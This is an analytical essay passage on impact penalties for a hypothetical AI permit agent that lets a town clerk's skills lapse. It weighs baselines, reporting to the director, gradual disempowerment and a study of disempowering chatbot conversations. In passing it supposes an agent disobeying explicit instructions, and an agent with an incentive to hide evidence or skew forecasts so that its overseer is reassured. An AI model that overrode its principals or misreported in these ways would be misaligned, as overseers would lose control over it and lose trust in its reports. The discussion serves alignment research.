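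*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a possible answer to the shutdown objection. It ranks five objectives in strict order: deference to people, keeping the off-switch within their reach, truthful reporting, limited side effects and, last, the task. No amount of task reward can outweigh a higher objective, so the 4 points would give the agent no reason to resist the director. The paper's proofs assume that designers can measure all five objectives reliably. For side effects, it proposes a version of attainable utility that works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words). It says that agents working for hours with tools will need richer data, which would probably also be true of a permit assignment that lasts a year.

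Side effects rank above the task, so the agent would also adopt the rota if the measure counted the clerk's lapse in competence. But if the designer took "deference" to cover every instruction, not only instructions to stop, the director's request to take over all the applications would outrank the clerk's competence.

### Asking the director before the clerk lapses

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty should prompt the designer to give feedback, which requires no new baseline. The agent calculates the penalty as before, but shows it to the director instead of subtracting it from its reward. This can help the clerk only if the penalty is high in month 2, which depends on the forecast.

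With inaction rollouts, the deviation in month 2 is still zero, so the agent would have nothing to report. Vika's post mentions using instead a single penalty that compares a forecast of the agent's own plan with a forecast in which it does nothing, so that the agent needn't keep track of time. In the comments she adds that the designer could compare the two forecasts after a random number of steps. The expected deviation is then about 0.21 for a full takeover, because the clerk has lapsed in ten of the 12 possible months, and zero for the rota. This calculation needs a complete model of the office, but it gives a warning on the first day, and the agent can repeat it every month.

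In month 2, the agent could then tell the director that the clerk has decided no applications for two months, that after a third month the clerk will no longer be able to decide them alone, and that this ability will not return by itself. It could also lay out the options for months 3 to 12.

| Plan for the remaining ten months | Months the AI decides | Months without a competent clerk |
|---|---|---|
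| The AI decides every month | 10 | 10 |
| The clerk decides in months 3, 6 and 9 | 7 | 1 |
| The clerk decides in months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 6 | 0 |
| The AI decides every month; the clerk takes a course in months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 10 | 0 |
| The AI stops now | 0 | 0 |

The director would probably like the fourth plan, but would have had no reason to think of it without hearing about the lapse. The table contains no β. The director compares the clerk's competence with permit decisions, so the agent doesn't have to convert one into the other.

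This method only gives the director information. If the director says to carry on, the clerk lapses in month 3, as with a weight of zero. If the director chooses the rota, the agent slows down. If the director hasn't answered by the start of month 3, the sensible rule is to leave that month to the clerk. Waiting means the clerk makes that month's decisions instead of the AI, while going ahead closes an option the director may have wanted.

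A dated baseline works better as the source of such a report than as the basis for a penalty, because an agent that loses no reward when the clerk retires has no reason to hide the retirement forms. The second company's AI could report in month 13 that the office has had no competent clerk since month 3, without being penalized 3β for someone else's decision. The director would get this report while deciding whether to renew, whereas a baseline that restarts in month 13 would show no deviation.

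But the agent still earns a point for every month it decides, so it gains if the director reads a reassuring forecast. It might estimate that clerks stay competent for six idle months instead of three. A designer could have a separate system make the forecast, much as Overman and Bayati have weaker models score a stronger model's proposals. The designer also has to decide what counts as a high penalty. With the four-option list, any threshold below 0.25 would make the agent ask about the paper forms as urgently as about the clerk, and a director who received many such questions would probably start approving them without reading them. The lists of permitted changes limit the number of questions for the same reason.

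Evaluations of current agents include a simpler form of this idea. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a paper on the safety of language model agents, has a model grade an agent's tool calls, the actions it takes through software. The instructions tell the grader to check whether the agent made risky calls without first explaining the risk to the user and asking permission. The permit agent's calls in month 3 would look no riskier than those in month 1 unless the grader also knew how long the clerk had been idle.

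## Whether a principal's request should exempt the displacement

Suppose the agent warns the director in month 2 that the clerk is about to lose the ability to decide applications, and the director tells it to carry on. Many people would say that any penalty for the lapse would now be a mistake. If they are right, the rules that exempt requested displacement are working properly. Others think the director's request can settle only part of what is at stake.

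### Reasons to let the request decide

The director runs the office and may decide who does which work there. If a software company sells the town a permit agent with a heavy penalty for displacing clerks, the company has overruled the director on staffing. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes this complaint more generally. If an AI refuses to use gendered language in an email because of its alignment, the user has to live by values that other people chose. Any coercion comes from whoever set the constraint, not from the AI, and whether the constraint is coercive depends on the circumstances. For example, a town that can easily buy another permit agent has less to complain about than a town with only one supplier.

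An agent that lets the clerk's skills lapse applies the director's priorities to a person who had no say in them. The director's authority may justify that, but the clerk still loses the skills, and a designer can respect that authority and still count the loss.

The argument from control is probably stronger. People want to be able to direct AI agents, especially when an agent's judgement may be wrong. With a weight of 5 and the inaction baseline, the permit agent keeps to the rota no matter how often the director tells it to decide every month. An agent that disobeys explicit instructions in order to protect a clerk might do the same to protect other things.

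An obedient agent can also leave the director with less control, though only later. Once the clerk has lapsed, switching the agent off means issuing no permits, so the director will hesitate to do it even if the agent has started making bad decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The clerk's lapse removes the replacement option. By accepting the rota, the director would give up some control over this month's work to avoid losing some control over next year's.

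Krakovna's point that a baseline shows what happens by default, not what should happen, implies that the measurement should include the clerk's lapse, even though the director requested the displacement. Posting as Vika, she told a reader, Adam Shimi, that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. By that test, the lapse is part of the permit agent's impact, because the clerk would have stayed competent without it. Krakovna's point might also seem to favour an exemption, since nobody designed the penalty to judge whether clerks should keep their jobs. But a designer who writes the director's permission into the baseline turns the baseline into a statement of what should happen.

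The formula uses one number both to measure a change and to deter the agent from causing it. The arguments from authority and control are objections to the deterrent, but they give no reason to stop measuring, because an agent that only shows the director the figure does not overrule anyone.

Delegation also often makes people better off. The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and its writer thinks refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Applicants may care much more about quick and fair decisions than about who makes them.

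The formula already counts such benefits in the task reward, though. If the AI's decisions are worth 2 points a month instead of 1, a full takeover beats the rota at any weight below 3.2 under the inaction baseline, up from 1.6. An exemption removes the loss from the formula without adding to the benefit, so the takeover would go ahead even if the AI were barely better than the clerk.

### What a request leaves out

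The director asked for decisions, not for a clerk who has forgotten the building rules. A defender of the exemption can answer that every instruction has consequences that go unmentioned. Someone who orders an omelette accepts the broken eggs without mentioning them, and an agent that treated every unmentioned consequence as forbidden would be useless.

A request implies acceptance of its consequences when they are obvious and immediate. But a director who asks an AI to take over a clerk's work may not know that the clerk will lose competence after three idle months, by which time the office will have got used to the arrangement. Even if the wording of the request shows that the director meant to accept that loss, it doesn't show that the director was entitled to accept it on the clerk's behalf. The case for an exemption therefore depends a good deal on who is asking and who bears the loss.

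### When people hand over their own roles

Suppose the clerk is self-employed and asks an AI to take over the work. The person making the request is also the person who will lose the skill, so the objection about permission no longer applies. An agent that insisted on its owner practising every third month would be a nuisance, and this is the strongest case for an exemption. The remaining worry is that people may later regret what they approved.

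In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. The researchers call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone who values a forest has no time to write a public comment on a plan to clear it and asks an AI to draft one. If the draft misstates their position, submitting it doesn't express their values, even though they could still have written the comment themselves.

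A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe on the AI's potential to distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over actions that ought to express their values. More than 95% of these ratings were within one level of human ratings, and the first filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarized them to protect users' privacy.

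Anthropic's *disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, gives the severe rates in the table's second column. The third column counts conversations with signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user expressing regret. It includes moderate cases, so one of its figures is higher than the severe rate.

| What the AI might do | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
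| Distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Make moral judgements for the user | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Take over value-laden actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 each day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

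Users had usually asked for the help they received. In the conversations about actions, they requested complete scripts for messages to partners or employers and often seemed to send them unchanged. In about 50 cases, people who had sent such messages to partners or relatives regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers studied how users felt about these conversations using more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. So did conversations in which users had already adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average only when users had acted on the AI's script or moral verdict, and the signs of that often included regret. It seems that users marked the AI down when they noticed the harm, and those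 with false beliefs mostly hadn't noticed.

Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, so the researchers also checked whether such a model would encourage this behaviour. They used Claude to produce 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering ones much. The model scored such answers lower than the raw ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them.

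The study covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses regret that users never mentioned to Claude. The models that classified the conversations made mistakes. People who leave ratings aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less disempowering answer to the same question. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed. They also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, which would partly support the exemption.

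Sharma and colleagues don't measure displacement either. They say that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. On their definition, forgetting the building rules disempowers a clerk only if the clerk needed those rules to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their own values.

Even so, the ratings are a reason not to use the principal's approval as the test of harm. Approval was above average in many of the conversations that worried the researchers, and it fell mainly where people could see what had gone wrong. If a system raised its penalty weight only when users reported harm, these conversations would produce few reports and the weight would drift down. Similarly, everything works well for the self-employed clerk in month 4, and the loss becomes visible only when the clerk tries to decide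 an application again.

This is a reason to warn people before they lose a skill, but hardly a reason to overrule them. Sharma and colleagues think that people must discover their own values and that an AI which substitutes its own judgement, even with kind intentions, can disempower them too. If someone has been warned and still wants to hand over their own work, an exemption seems fair.

### When an employer replaces staff

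An employer's approval is a worse test than a user's, because the employer doesn't bear the loss. Users who regretted a message had at least seen its effect on their own lives, but the director may never find out what the clerk can no longer do.

Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's loss in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. They use empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens afterwards, or how much the actions reveal about the outcome. If the clerk grants half of all applications and every decision stands, the clerk's empowerment is 1 bit per decision. If the AI makes the decisions regardless of what the clerk does, it is 0 bits, although applicants still get their permits. The bystander's loss is their empowerment alongside a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus their empowerment alongside the trained one.

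The researchers tested this in small grid worlds where an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. They trained the assistant only to increase the user's empowerment. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and a more capable assistant didn't always cause a greater loss. So the loss was not simply a necessary result of helping the user. The people in these worlds are simulated and don't adapt to the assistant, whereas a real clerk would.

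In the office, this measure would count the takeover from month 1, because the clerk's decisions stop mattering as soon as the clerk stops making them. The director can object that this is what a handover means. Employers have always moved staff and bought machines, and a penalty that treated every such change as damage would get in the way of ordinary business. The director might add that employment law and contracts, not a software system's reward function, should protect the clerk.

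That objection seems right about the work itself. An employer can reasonably decide that the clerk will stop deciding applications, and a designer could exempt that part. The clerk's competence is different, because the director can have the agent decide applications and still keep the clerk's competence from lapsing by paying for a course every third month. If the exemption also covers the loss of competence, the agent has no reason to mention the course.

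### When everyone makes the same request

An employer's request may also be weak evidence of what the employer would prefer if others weren't making the same request. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society through ordinary adoption of AI, without any AI seeking power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. Once AI supplies the work and thought, the second kind of influence disappears, and the first weakens because people have less to bargain with.

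Firms that keep strict human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. Regulation adds to the pressure because employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security for people, but few equivalent rules apply to AI systems. Firms and workers also invest less in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes that outcome more likely. A young clerk who expects an AI to decide permits within five years has little reason to learn the job well. Each AI may still "function as requested locally" while society drifts away from what people want.

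Requests that are each sensible can together produce a loss nobody chose. In a small example, ten towns each have one permit clerk, and a competent clerk from any of them can fill in for the others if their AIs fail. As before, a town gives up 4 points a year by keeping its clerk in practice with the rota. If no competent clerk is left in the region, each town expects to lose 3 points a year to failures nobody can cover. Every director gains 4 points by letting the clerk fall out of practice and loses at most 3, so all ten do it, and each town ends the year with 9 points. If one town had kept its clerk in practice and all ten had split the 4-point loss, each would have ended with 11.6.

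The directors all reasoned soundly, and each AI did only what its director asked. An impact penalty could help if the agents' lists included "someone in the region can decide applications". Suppose the towns hand over one at a time, a year apart, and renew their agents' assignments every year. Under the inaction baseline, the first nine agents incur no penalty for this entry, because the region still has a competent clerk. The tenth incurs 2.5β. At any weight above 1.6, that agent would score higher with the rota than with a full takeover. Above 4, it would also have no reason to let its clerk lapse in the last month of the year, so the region would keep a competent clerk, as the ten towns together would have wanted. But the tenth director also asked for a full takeover, so an exemption for requested displacement would remove the only penalty that could have prevented the loss. Even without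 the exemption, the method depends on a designer who thinks about the region when building an agent for one town.

Critics doubt that this kind of drift would go very far. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the argument one of the smarter ones around but asks when humans were ever in control. An individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but societies rarely unite that way. The writer sees no real argument that AIs would collude against people and expects checks and balances to persist.

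Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on collusion, and the ten directors never spoke to one another. The question about control is harder to dismiss, because a claim about lost influence also needs a baseline. They answer that humans have never fully controlled their societies, but societies have always depended on human participation, which limited how badly they could treat people.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes the more specific objection that people will still own the capital when their labour is worthless, so income will flow to human owners, and governments can tax whatever AIs earn. Power would then concentrate in a few people instead of leaving humanity altogether. It gives a rough guess that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though AI is well aligned are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.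 It also suggests that the problem would develop slowly enough for people to deal with it along the way.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about owners in a podcast episode that Robert Wiblin posted. His example was the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a related formal argument that AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Laws could still protect people, but people would then have to trust whatever enforced those laws, either another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself.

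This dispute is mostly about whether owners and rulers would eventually lose power too. The critic who expects power to concentrate accepts that most people could lose theirs, and the clerk is one of them. Waiting to see what happens is also less attractive to the clerk, because the office can easily reverse the takeover only in the first two months.

### When a public body delegates decisions about citizens

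The permit office belongs to a town, so the director is more than an employer. The AI's decisions bind residents who didn't ask for it. Some of them will gain. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect AI-run administration to make services more efficient and reduce low-level corruption, and a resident who has waited two months for a permit may want the AI more than the director does.

Residents could lose a person inside the office who can use discretion. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human officials apply the law with judgement and can refuse an order, and that citizens can question them and hold them to account. They also list reasons a government might prefer AI, including that AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. So a quality that makes the AI attractive to the director is a loss for the residents.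 If the director asks the agent to refuse permits to a political opponent, where a clerk might have objected, the director's approval is no evidence that the residents haven't been harmed.

The best reply is that a town's government has authority that a private employer lacks. Residents elected the council, the council appointed the director, and if residents dislike the AI they can vote for a council that will remove it. A software designer who builds in protection for the clerk has no such mandate. This favours leaving the choice to the council rather than to the designer or the director. The argument also assumes that the council can change its mind later, as Sienicki and Sienicki require of an arrangement that doesn't disempower people.

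For a public body, the director's request alone should probably not exempt the lapse in human skill. The agent could count it and report it to the council, whose members could accept it in public or pay to keep someone in practice. If they accept it and a later council wants people to make the decisions again, that council will first have to find or train someone who can.
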